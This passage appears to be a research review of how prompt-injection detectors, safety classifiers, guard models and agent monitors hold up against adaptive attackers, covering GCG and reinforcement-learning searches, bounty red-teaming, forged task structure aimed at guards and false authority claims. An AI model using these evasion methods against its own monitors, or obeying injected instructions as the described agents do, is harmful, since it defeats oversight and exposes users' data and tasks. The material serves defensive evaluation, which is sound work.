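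The training is a game between the detection model and a simulated attacker. Let f be the protected model and y the output the attacker wants from it. Let ℓ(k; h, x) be the negative log-probability that h repeats the key after reading x, and ℓ(y; f, x) the negative log-probability that f outputs y. With x for an injected text and c for a clean one, training solves

min over h of { mean of max over x of [ −ℓ(k; h, x) − α ℓ(y; f, x) ] + β × mean of ℓ(k; h, c) }.

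In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for a text that makes both the detection model repeat the key and the protected model do the injected task. The outer minimisation trains the detection model to omit the key even on that text, while the last term trains it to repeat the key on clean text. The weights α and β balance these goals.

Nobody can solve this exactly, because it would require finding the best possible attack at every stage of training. Liu and colleagues approximated it by alternating between short GCG searches and updates to the detection model. To save computation, each search optimised a single string, shared across all examples, to go between the clean text and the injected task. The default was three rounds, each with a ten-step search. Training took about three hours on one GPU.

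### DataSentinel's own tests

Liu and colleagues used seven language tasks, including spam detection, summarisation and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). Each task served both as the user's task and as the one the attacker wanted instead. The injected texts, 35,700 in total, came from nine existing attacks, six written by hand and three optimised against the protected model. The miss rate on these texts was close to zero and never above 7%, and the false positive rate was at most 1%.

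They then tested attacks adapted to DataSentinel, in which the attacker knew everything except the key. Two hand-written attacks never got past the detector. A third attack used GCG with both losses and changed the key at every step, so that the text would work with a key the attacker had never seen. The table shows the miss rates under this GCG attack, always with sentiment analysis as the injected task. The middle column is for a detection model Liu and colleagues fine-tuned without the simulated attacker.

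| User's task | Known-answer detection, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without simulated attacks | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate speech detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Language inference | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |

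The last row is an exception because the attacker wants the user's task done, but with a different answer. The attacker can then change the text being analysed without adding an instruction, so the detection model has no injected instruction to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and claim robustness only for injections that contain an instruction to do a different task.

In the other six rows, DataSentinel clearly outperformed the two alternatives under the same kind of attack. However, the attack was modest. It ran for 50 steps, a tenth of the original GCG budget, and tried to make the detection model output exactly the key, although any output containing the key would have passed. The reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, also worried that the defence might become easier to evade as language models got better at following instructions.

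### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel without gradients. They used a language model to write the injections and gave it the section of the DataSentinel paper that explains the method. In each session it made five attempts, receiving the system's output and a score after each one. The score combined how likely the protected model was to give the attacker's answer with how likely the detection model was to repeat the key. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour high-scoring attempts.

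They tested two of Liu and colleagues' tasks, redirecting sentiment analysis to spam detection and the reverse. The injections got past DataSentinel every time. In both directions, the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The closest comparison in the earlier evaluation is the spam detection row of the table, where GCG got past the detector in 1% of cases.

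The successful injections were readable text. Nasr and colleagues print an example that presents the attacker's task as a fuller description of the model's existing task. This blurs the distinction that Liu and colleagues' claim depends on, because an instruction to do a different task can look like a clarification of the user's instruction.

GCG was unlikely to find such a text because a short search that swaps single tokens tends to produce odd strings near its starting point, while rewriting whole sentences requires many changes that may help only in combination. Liu and colleagues' hand-written attacks used whole sentences, but they did not revise the wording after it failed. The evaluation therefore included attacks designed for the defence, but no attacker who could repeatedly reword an injection in response to feedback.

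The training also shows that a small budget can be misleading. The attacking model's early attempts against DataSentinel all scored poorly. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. Its scores against other defences rose more gradually. A tester who had stopped before the jump in scores against DataSentinel would have concluded that it was robust to reinforcement learning too.

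Passing a GCG test is evidence of robustness to only one search method at one budget. The 1% miss rate here was a lower bound too loose to be of much use. Nasr and colleagues ran a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences they studied.

Their result covers only two short classification tasks, with no tools and no long documents. The attacker didn't need gradients but needed probabilities from both the protected model and the detection model, which a hosted service might not reveal. Since the method is public, an attacker could get the detector's probabilities from a private copy with substitute keys. Three months earlier, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) had reported in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that injections could cut the detection rate of such key-based detectors to as little as 1.5%, without white-box access or any optimisation.

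### Later work by DataSentinel's developers

Liu and colleagues listed stronger adaptive attacks as future work. Three of them also helped develop PIShield, a detector based on a model's internal signals that Gupta and Tembey later tested. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the detector with DataSentinel on new data and found that DataSentinel had problems unrelated to adaptive attackers. It flagged every harmless text in two collections of long documents and missed 38% and 44% of the injections in two existing attack collections.

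The false alarms may come from its training data, 500 short news texts. An agent that reads long web pages could not use a detector that flags all of them. The developers who made the comparison were promoting a newer detector, but they were reporting poor results for their own earlier work.

They also say that PIShield withstands attackers with white-box access. Gupta and Tembey's results give reason for caution, because PIShield did poorly on the injections that worked against Qwen, even though nobody had optimised those injections against PIShield.

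Other developers still publish detectors before testing them against adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) evaluates a new injection detector on three benchmarks but leaves these tests to a later revision, though it calls robustness to adaptive attacks "the most important open question".

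## Search by language models and by people against injection detectors

The attack that defeated DataSentinel used a language model that wrote readable injections and learned from the results. Nasr and colleagues used a related method against four other detectors: Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. They showed the attacking model a growing collection of its past attempts rather than changing its weights.

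### How the search works

The search handles one test case at a time. In each round, the attacking software picks some earlier attempts, partly at random and partly from the most promising ones, and passes them with their feedback to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes new candidates. The software plants each candidate in a tool result, runs the guarded agent, and records what the agent did, whether the detector flagged the text, and the detector's confidence. Another language model rates the attempt from 1 to 10.

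The rating distinguishes attempts that nearly succeeded from those that came nowhere close, which a record of only success or failure would not do. The software also keeps good candidates of different lengths and kinds so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo cases involving office chat, travel and workplace tasks, with up to 800 queries to the guarded system per case. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the injected task, whether or not it also finished the user's task. For comparison, they ran the fixed text that AgentDojo uses as its standard injection.

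This attacker has black-box access with scores, which anyone can also get from a private copy of the three detectors with public weights.

### Four detectors in front of the same agent

The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The utility figures cover all 97 of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks.

| Detector | Attack success, fixed injection | Attack success, search | Median queries to first success | Utility |
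|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

The same search also attacked the agent without a detector, so the table roughly shows what each detector added. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 29 percentage points, and Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor each lowered it by ten or less. The success rate against PIGuard was 71% over 80 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 80%. Testing only the fixed injection would have suggested that PIGuard stopped every attack.

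The detectors also raised the median number of queries in a successful search, but only from 13 to between 21 and 46. The median excludes failed searches, so it understates the work needed against PIGuard, where the search failed in 29% of cases. Each query is a complete agent session and costs far more than one of the 256,000 forward passes in a standard GCG run, but almost anyone could afford a few dozen sessions.

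Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on either the attacks or the legitimate tasks. That fits its focus on explicit attack techniques, because many of the successful injections read like routine office notes.

Protect AI and PIGuard each cut the number of tasks the agent completed from 72 of 97 to 38. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' limited protection would remain if an operator tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate. But frequent flagging probably does not fully explain PIGuard's better result, because Protect AI caused the same drop in completed tasks and the search still evaded it 90% of the time.

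Nasr and colleagues excluded some of the 80 cases from that 90% attack success rate and from the query count for Protect AI. In these cases, the injection told the agent to find a secret and send it to the attacker, but Protect AI wrongly flagged the secret itself as an attack and removed it from the tool results, so no injection could have succeeded. Excluding them makes sense for measuring whether the detector recognises injections. But a user would still have been protected in those cases, if only by accident, and the success rate over all 80 would be lower.

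The exclusion also helps explain why the search succeeded more often on GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI (81% of cases) than without a detector (75%). Leaving out impossible cases raises the rate, and results also vary a good deal between runs, so the figures don't show that Protect AI helped the attacker. The rate was 75% with Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so every detector would have had a perfect score in a static test on this model.

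Nasr and colleagues say that stacking several detectors doesn't solve the problem, but their detailed results cover only one detector at a time. Their closest test to a stack puts a detector in front of Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to ignore injections. Against PIGuard, the search succeeded 64% of the time with this model and 61% with ordinary Llama 3.3. Against Model Armor, it succeeded 82% of the time with either model. The fine-tuning therefore added no measurable protection once a detector was in place, although without a detector it had cut the fixed injection's success rate from 35% to 5%.

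Giving the attacking model a description of the defence can make the search more successful. MELON is a detector that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no description of the defence and in 95% when it had one.

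### Why the detectors did not face GCG

Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to a chat model's prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The study doesn't show whether gradient attacks would have done better or worse than text search against the four detectors.

They prefer to search over text because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour sharply and unpredictably, which makes a gradient a poor guide to the next edit. GCG also needs careful tuning, and outsiders cannot compute gradients for Model Armor because Google does not publish its weights.

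The text search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues ran it only once per case. They expect several independent runs to find more successful attacks, particularly against GPT-5 Mini. The 71% against PIGuard may therefore depend as much on the search being run only once as on the detector.

### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge combined one user task, one injected task and one model, with or without a defence. Participants wrote an injection, submitted it and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was present. Shorter successful injections scored more points.

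The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, but this compares many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who each attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Participants as a group also needed fewer queries, but Nasr and colleagues caution that people divided their effort unevenly between scenarios.

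Attacks succeeded in every scenario, but not always easily. In the Protect AI challenge, the share of submissions that worked on GPT-5 rounds to 0.0% with or without the detector, so fewer than one in 2,000 succeeded.

For other models, the share of successful submissions was often higher with a detector than without one. The next table shows some of these rates.

| Detector | Agent | Success per submission, no detector | Success per submission, with detector |
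|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.1% | 8.0% |

These figures don't show that the detectors did harm. When a detector flags an injection, the agent doesn't see it; otherwise, the agent reads the same text it would have read without the detector. Neither outcome makes a given text more persuasive, so the difference most likely comes from who submitted which texts.

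The scoring rules probably had a large effect on the success rates. A participant who had found a working injection could gain points by submitting shorter versions, many of which would also work. If 90 of 1,000 submissions to a challenge succeed, the rate is 9%. If one expert then submits 200 shortened versions of a winning text and 190 work, the rate rises to 23%, although the system is no easier to attack. Beginners who submit hundreds of hopeless texts can just as easily lower the rate in another challenge.

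The pattern was the same for spotlighting, a defence that only marks outside text for the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submitted attacks succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. Measuring a detector's effect would require replaying the same texts with the detector on and off, which Nasr and colleagues did not report doing.

### Human red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers

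Anthropic's tests of its own guards had a very different outcome. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe one guard for prompts and another for responses, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They invited 405 people to attack a Claude model protected by a prototype of this system, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

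Sharma and colleagues estimate from activity logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No submitted attack produced answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The best attack produced six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. One reported attack appeared to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the response guard had flagged the answer.

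The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller guards that raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these guards and 14% without them. The thousands of hours of human attacks targeted the prototype, so they don't show whether its replacement, which has the low refusal rate, is equally robust.

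Anthropic later found that people could beat this design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a version with separate prompt and response guards, then three successors. The first successor is a single guard that reads the response together with the prompt. The second adds a guard that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to one that uses more. The third screens first with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations.

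In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to the single guard's.

| System | Human testing | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks found | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response guards | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | about 67% |
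| Single guard for prompt and response | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 100% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 queries | 5 | none in the bounty programme | about 19% |
| Two-stage screening with probes | over 1,700 hours | lowest rate of the four | none | under 2.5% |

The final system flagged 0.05% of conversations in real traffic, well below the 1% false positive rate at which researchers often compare injection detectors.

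The improvement from the first row to the second may be due to chance. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious breaks, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The standard for a universal jailbreak may also differ between rows. For the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues count attacks that got answers to every question with half the detail of an unguarded model. For the last two, they say that no attack got answers to every question with detail comparable to an unguarded model's, which is harder to achieve. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

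An attack that gets past the guard can also make the protected model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older design to harmless graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

The quality of the guards is only one of several differences between these results and those of Nasr and colleagues. An injection succeeds if it makes one agent take one unwanted action, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on a set of questions. Anthropic's guards look for a narrow range of dangerous content and can check the answer as well as the question, while an injection detector has to recognise an instruction that may be harmless in itself. Attackers also can't download Anthropic's guards and search against a private copy.

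Anthropic ran all these tests itself. Neither paper reports a search in which the attacker receives the guard's score after every attempt, as Nasr and colleagues' program did. The results are good evidence that skilled people need many hours to beat the latest system through its normal interface, but they don't show how well it would resist an attacker with more access.

### Revised injections against a browser agent

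*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that starts from injections found on real websites. The team, which includes researchers from Perplexity, the maker of an AI search engine, collected 38,675 pairs of web pages, identical except for an injection in one page of each pair. Most of the injections come from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

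They also built an attack program, BrowseSafe-Adapt, which tries the original injection first. If that fails, one language model reviews what the agent did and another rewrites the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded between 0.5% and 4% of the time, depending on the agent. After revision, they succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against five other models.

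Chen and colleagues then put a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of one of these agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They had trained the detector on their own page pairs. When it flags a page, the software replaces the page with a notice and the agent continues.

| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
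| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Attacks that change files, messages or other data, within 64 attempts | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector caught 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but an attacker who could keep trying succeeded on 84% of the tasks. Almost all of those successes, 848 of 862, came from pages that the detector had let through. The detector slowed attacks and stopped some, particularly those that had to change data. It is a much stronger defence against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

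At the setting tested, the detector also falsely flagged 6.9% of clean pages. Another setting flags only 0.9% of clean pages in the same format. It would probably miss more revised injections, but Chen and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack against it.

An agent that completes the user's task may still have carried out an attack. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed data behind the detector, the agent also completed the user's task. The user would have received the expected result and might not have noticed anything wrong.

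Chen and colleagues also compared how 15 models behaved when asked to detect an injection and when carrying out a task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page in the separate detection test. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that recognises injections will ignore them while carrying out a task. This somewhat supports running detection as a separate step, even when the detector is the agent's own model.

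### A filter that looks for known secrets

Some developers avoid classifiers and check for specific strings instead. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, one of them with no defence. The researchers placed three secrets, such as an access token, in the hidden instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model then tried to extract them through the chat window, making ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and revising its approach after each. Because the attacker is the user, this tests direct rather than indirect prompt injection.

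One configuration contained a guard, in which fixed patterns blocked common attack phrases and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a classifier, screened the rest. It was the first defended configuration to fail, in round 39. Four others relied on the protected model itself, through security rules, markers around the user's text or similar measures, and lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. In each case, the attacker made little progress for a long time and then suddenly extracted most or all of the secrets. A 25-round test had produced only minor or partial leaks in these configurations.

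The two configurations that never leaked both used an output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the total is unclear.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how well guards work in general. The filter works because the operator knows in advance which strings must not appear, and no such list exists for harmful advice or for the many ways to word an injection. The scoring also made success more likely, because the scorer too looked for exact text from the hidden instructions. If the model had written a secret backwards or in code, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a check based on meaning.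 They also tested only single messages, not longer conversations.

The paper's own results weaken the claim that only the output filter held. When all the other defences were combined without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks counted as leaks, with a top score of 0.10. A single exposed secret would have scored 0.30, so these leaks contained only the chatbot's assigned name or fragments of its instructions. According to the scoring, the combination protected all three secrets. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind, and the paper recommends the company's product.

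If a system has to protect a known password, code that searches for the password is still more dependable than a classifier. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping the password out of the model's instructions, which is better.

### Constraining actions instead of classifying text

Another approach is to limit what an agent can do if an injection misleads it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email. Software outside the model can allow the agent to read that email and nothing else. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the software blocks the agent from doing so, however convincing the instruction is.

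Nasr and colleagues left out a group of such defences, including CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. In most of their test cases, the attack was certain to fail because the injection could not alter the plan. They also say these defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. For example, an agent told to "do whatever this email asks" can't plan its actions before reading the email.

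Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that developers have tested these systems mostly on fixed attacks, just as they once tested detectors. They propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and can attack it in several ways:

- optimise text against the deployed policy, using methods such as GCG
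- make untrusted text appear to come from a trusted source
- persuade the user to approve a harmful action
- leak data indirectly, for example through the errors that a program produces

The tester would then report the attack success rate, the utility compared with an undefended agent, the number of times the agent asks the user for approval, and the extra computation. The number of approval requests matters because a user who sees too many may start to accept them without reading.

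Narisetty and colleagues carried out a small part of this plan on Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a set of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task proceeds. In the adaptive attack, the researchers tried to make the injected action look legitimate to that model. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They averaged three runs over banking, office-chat and workplace tasks.

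| Condition | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard injection | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard injection | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive injection | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording, meant to reassure the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey the injection. They did not test this explanation by trying the adaptive injection on an undefended agent. They also did not run a GCG attack or an attack limited to actions the rules allow. The workplace tasks add nothing to the comparison, because no attack succeeded on them even without a defence. The researchers work for a company that is building a similar product, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

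Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. These losses are similar in scale to those that Protect AI and PIGuard caused with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the agents and tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

Limits on actions also don't stop injections that only change what the agent tells the user, for example by making a summary misleading, because the agent makes no forbidden tool call. In Chen and colleagues' test, these attacks were the hardest to stop, and 91% of them succeeded despite the detector.

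## Injected instructions aimed at the guard itself

An attacker can also write text meant to change how the guard does its job, unlike the injections in the last two sections, which carried orders for an agent and only had to look harmless to the detector. A guard that generates its verdict as text receives its policy, its task and the text under review as one sequence of tokens. The operator wrote the first two and the attacker may have written the third, but the same network processes all three and has learned only from examples which parts to follow and which to judge. If the text under review resembles part of the task, the guard may treat it as such. Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard might have this weakness. Guards can also depart from their task without an attacker, as Young's "helpful mode" showed.

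An encoder with a classification head, such as Prompt Guard 2, cannot follow instructions and has no written task for an attacker to override. However, wording that was common in its harmless training examples can lower the score, whatever instructions the text contains. This is probably why injections that read like office notes got past it in Nasr and colleagues' search.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added the same misleading statement to texts that both kinds of guard had to classify. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged more injections than before. The two guards had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they were built. Prompt Guard 2 may have flagged more because it learned to recognise text that tries to steer a model, including text that tries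 to steer the guard itself.

### Five guards and forged task structure

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested five open-weight guards in October 2026 and found that forged task structure got harmful text past all of them. One was Shieldstral, which Mistral AI released in August 2026.

The table shows each guard's errors without an attack, then the share of its correct detections that three kinds of added text overturned. Kanwat chose one forgery before the test and used separate data to revise it for Qwen3Guard. After the test, Kanwat also picked the strongest of 52 forgeries.

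| Guard | Miss rate, no attack | False positive rate | Lost to a plain instruction | Lost to the forgery chosen in advance | Lost to the strongest forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% | 20.2% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% | 0.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
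| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 71.7% | 100% |

ShieldGemma's 100% covers only the 28% of harmful texts that it flagged before the attack. If the texts each guard missed before the attack stay missed, the forgery chosen in advance raised ShieldGemma's miss rate from 72% to about 93% and Qwen3Guard's from 11% to about 84%. The two guards lost similar shares of their detections, but Qwen3Guard started with many more. Qwen3Guard also had the most false alarms, on a set that includes harmless texts chosen because guards tend to flag them.

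In the controls, plain instructions to the guard overturned at most 7% of detections on four of the five guards, so the forgeries did not work mainly by persuasion. Harmless text with no forged structure overturned 4.3% of Shieldstral's detections but 41.2% of Llama Guard 3's, so much of the Llama Guard result may come from a weakness to any added text. On ShieldGemma, a control that should have stopped the attack barely changed its success, and Kanwat attributes part of that result to generic evasion. A fix designed for one of these guards may not work for another.

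All these figures are miss rates on text the guard had flagged without an attack. Kanwat did not test whether a protected model would have acted on the text. Four of the guards were small versions, although in a separate check with the forgery added, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 cleared all 29 harmful requests it had previously flagged. The forgery may have broken the hosting provider's input format instead of misleading the guard.

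### Defences that Kanwat tested

Kanwat tested most defences only on Shieldstral. The first four rows of the table come from an experiment in which the forgery eliminated 100% of the undefended guard's detections, and the other rows come from one in which it eliminated 75%. The adaptive search could query the defended guard's score up to 300 times per text.

| Defence | Detections lost to fixed forgeries | Texts cleared by adaptive search |
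|---|---|---|
| Warning in the policy | no change | not tested |
| Escaping the guard's own markers | 88% | not tested |
| Removing the markers | 91% | not tested |
| Fence with a one-time random marker | 93% | not tested |
| Reserved boundary tokens, no training | 76.8% | not tested |
| Software that flags suspicious structure | 23.2% | not tested |
| Software that splits the text and scores each part | 23.4% | not tested |
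| Training | 0.8% to 1.6% | 47 of 50 |
| Training with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 34 of 50 |

Escaping did not fix the problem, although Kanwat had predicted it would. It rewrites the characters that make up the guard's markers, but the guard apparently still recognised the structure from the remaining text. Boundary tokens are stricter, because no text an attacker writes can produce them. They made no difference on their own, since the guard had not been trained to interpret them.

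The two software defences looked for a fixed list of patterns. They stopped every forgery that matched the list, and nearly all their failures came from patterns missing from it. The defence that flagged suspicious structure also flagged more than half of a set of harmless texts such as forms and chat logs.

Training worked much better against fixed forgeries. Write f₀ for the original guard's score, c for the whole text and S(c) for its parts. The new guard learns to give the text the score

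target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over s in S(c) of f₀(s) ).

Adding harmless material therefore should not lower the score, because the harmful part still determines it. A guard trained instead to match the original guard's score for the text before any additions blocked the forgeries almost as well. But when Kanwat attached harmful additions to harmless texts, that guard flagged 0.8% of them, while the guard trained on the maximum flagged all of them.

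The trained guard's AUROC was at most 0.01 below the original's, although the test was too small to rule out a larger drop. Without an attack, it still missed about 53% of harmful texts because it had learned to match the original guard. On Llama Guard 3, the same training cut the share of detections lost to fixed forgeries from 82% to 2.5%, but false alarms on harmless text with forged structure rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

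The adaptive search got past the trained guard on 94% of texts, usually with arrangements that the training had rarely included. GCG got past it on all 20 texts that Kanwat tried, with about a thirtieth of the original search budget per text. A control search that could add only harmless text, with no forged structure, succeeded on 26 of the 47 texts where the adaptive search had succeeded. About half of the attacks that still worked after training were therefore ordinary evasion, which separating the task from the text more cleanly would not prevent.

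### AgentWatcher's adaptive tests

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, April 2026), a monitor for agents. It first uses a language model's attention weights to find the passages that most influenced the agent's next action. A second language model then reads those passages with the user's task, the agent's action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It writes a short explanation and a verdict. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%, while utility fell only from 73% to 71%.

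Wang and colleagues ran the adaptive tests on a code-completion dataset. They wrote four additions aimed at the monitor and placed them around the injected instruction. They also adapted PAIR and TAP to maximise the average of two scores, one for misleading the agent and one for evading the monitor.

The last column of the table is the success rate with AgentWatcher divided by the rate without it. For a fixed text, this is the share of working attacks that the monitor missed. The column is blank for PAIR and TAP because these searches may find different texts when the monitor is on.

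| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, AgentWatcher | Working attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 32% | 3% | 9% |
| With a false claim that the setting is safe | 28% | 3% | 11% |
| With a false warning about lost utility | 21% | 4% | 19% |
| With a false boundary marker | 22% | 7% | 32% |
| With a false definition of an injection | 22% | 9% | 41% |
| PAIR | 55% | 6% | – |
| TAP | 60% | 8% | – |

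No attack succeeded more than 9% of the time, but the additions also made the injections less effective against the agent, which hides some of their effect on the monitor. With the false definition, the monitor missed about four in ten of the attacks that worked, compared with one in ten for plain injections. These ratios are rough because the underlying rates are low and rounded.

Wang and colleagues credit the markers that show the monitor where the untrusted text begins and ends. They did not test this explanation by running the monitor without the markers, and Kanwat's fences did little for Shieldstral. The monitor's rules may matter as much. Unlike those of a guard that looks for harmful content, they class text as an injection if it poses as a system message or tries to override the developer's instructions, so an appeal to the monitor can itself be grounds for flagging the text.

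The optimised attacks also had a weak objective. It averaged two scores, and an average, like the weighted sums used with GCG, can be high when a text achieves only one of the two goals. Wang and colleagues did not try GCG or reinforcement learning, and they caution that building defences against strong adaptive attacks "remains highly challenging".

### Separate fields, delimiters and fixed labels

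Markers have done badly against stronger attackers when protecting an agent instead of a guard. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting and 100% without it. Their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, which combines reserved delimiters with training. These results don't transfer directly to guards, which have a narrower job, but they are a reason to doubt that AgentWatcher's markers would withstand a longer search.

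A judge can also receive its task and the text in separate input fields, as TypeSafe AI's Jev does. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. Li and colleagues tested eight forgeries of its structured input, and none overturned a decision to block a harmful request. On phishing, the most effective forgeries made Jev pass 19% to 29% of the emails it had flagged. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev resists attacks when it has a clear rule to check and is more exposed when it has to weigh several cues.

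An adaptive search got harmful requests past Jev in 5 of 50 cases and past GPT-6 Astra, prompted as a judge, in 11 of 50. The difference could be due to chance. Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general models, and a judge that flags more text is harder to evade. Separate fields have held up in one small adaptive test, on the task where they had already resisted the fixed forgeries.

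Injected instructions can still mislead a language model that is limited to a fixed set of labels. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of security logs, found that false claims of authority hid 68% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier built on GPT-4o mini. Restricting the output to two labels helped less than cleaning the input, because the model had already read the false claim before it chose a label. An encoder with a fixed label head is a stronger defense, since its input contains no written task. But adaptive attackers have tested encoders more than any of the other remedies, and the search that beat Prompt Guard 2, an encoder, needed no instruction to the guard.

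### Judges that score attacks

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes prompted language models as the default judges of attack success. These judges have the same weakness, because they also read their criteria and the answer in one input.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three people on 596 model answers. One judge was HarmBench's trained classifier, and the other three were small general models given short instructions. The last column is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

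| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, 13B | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
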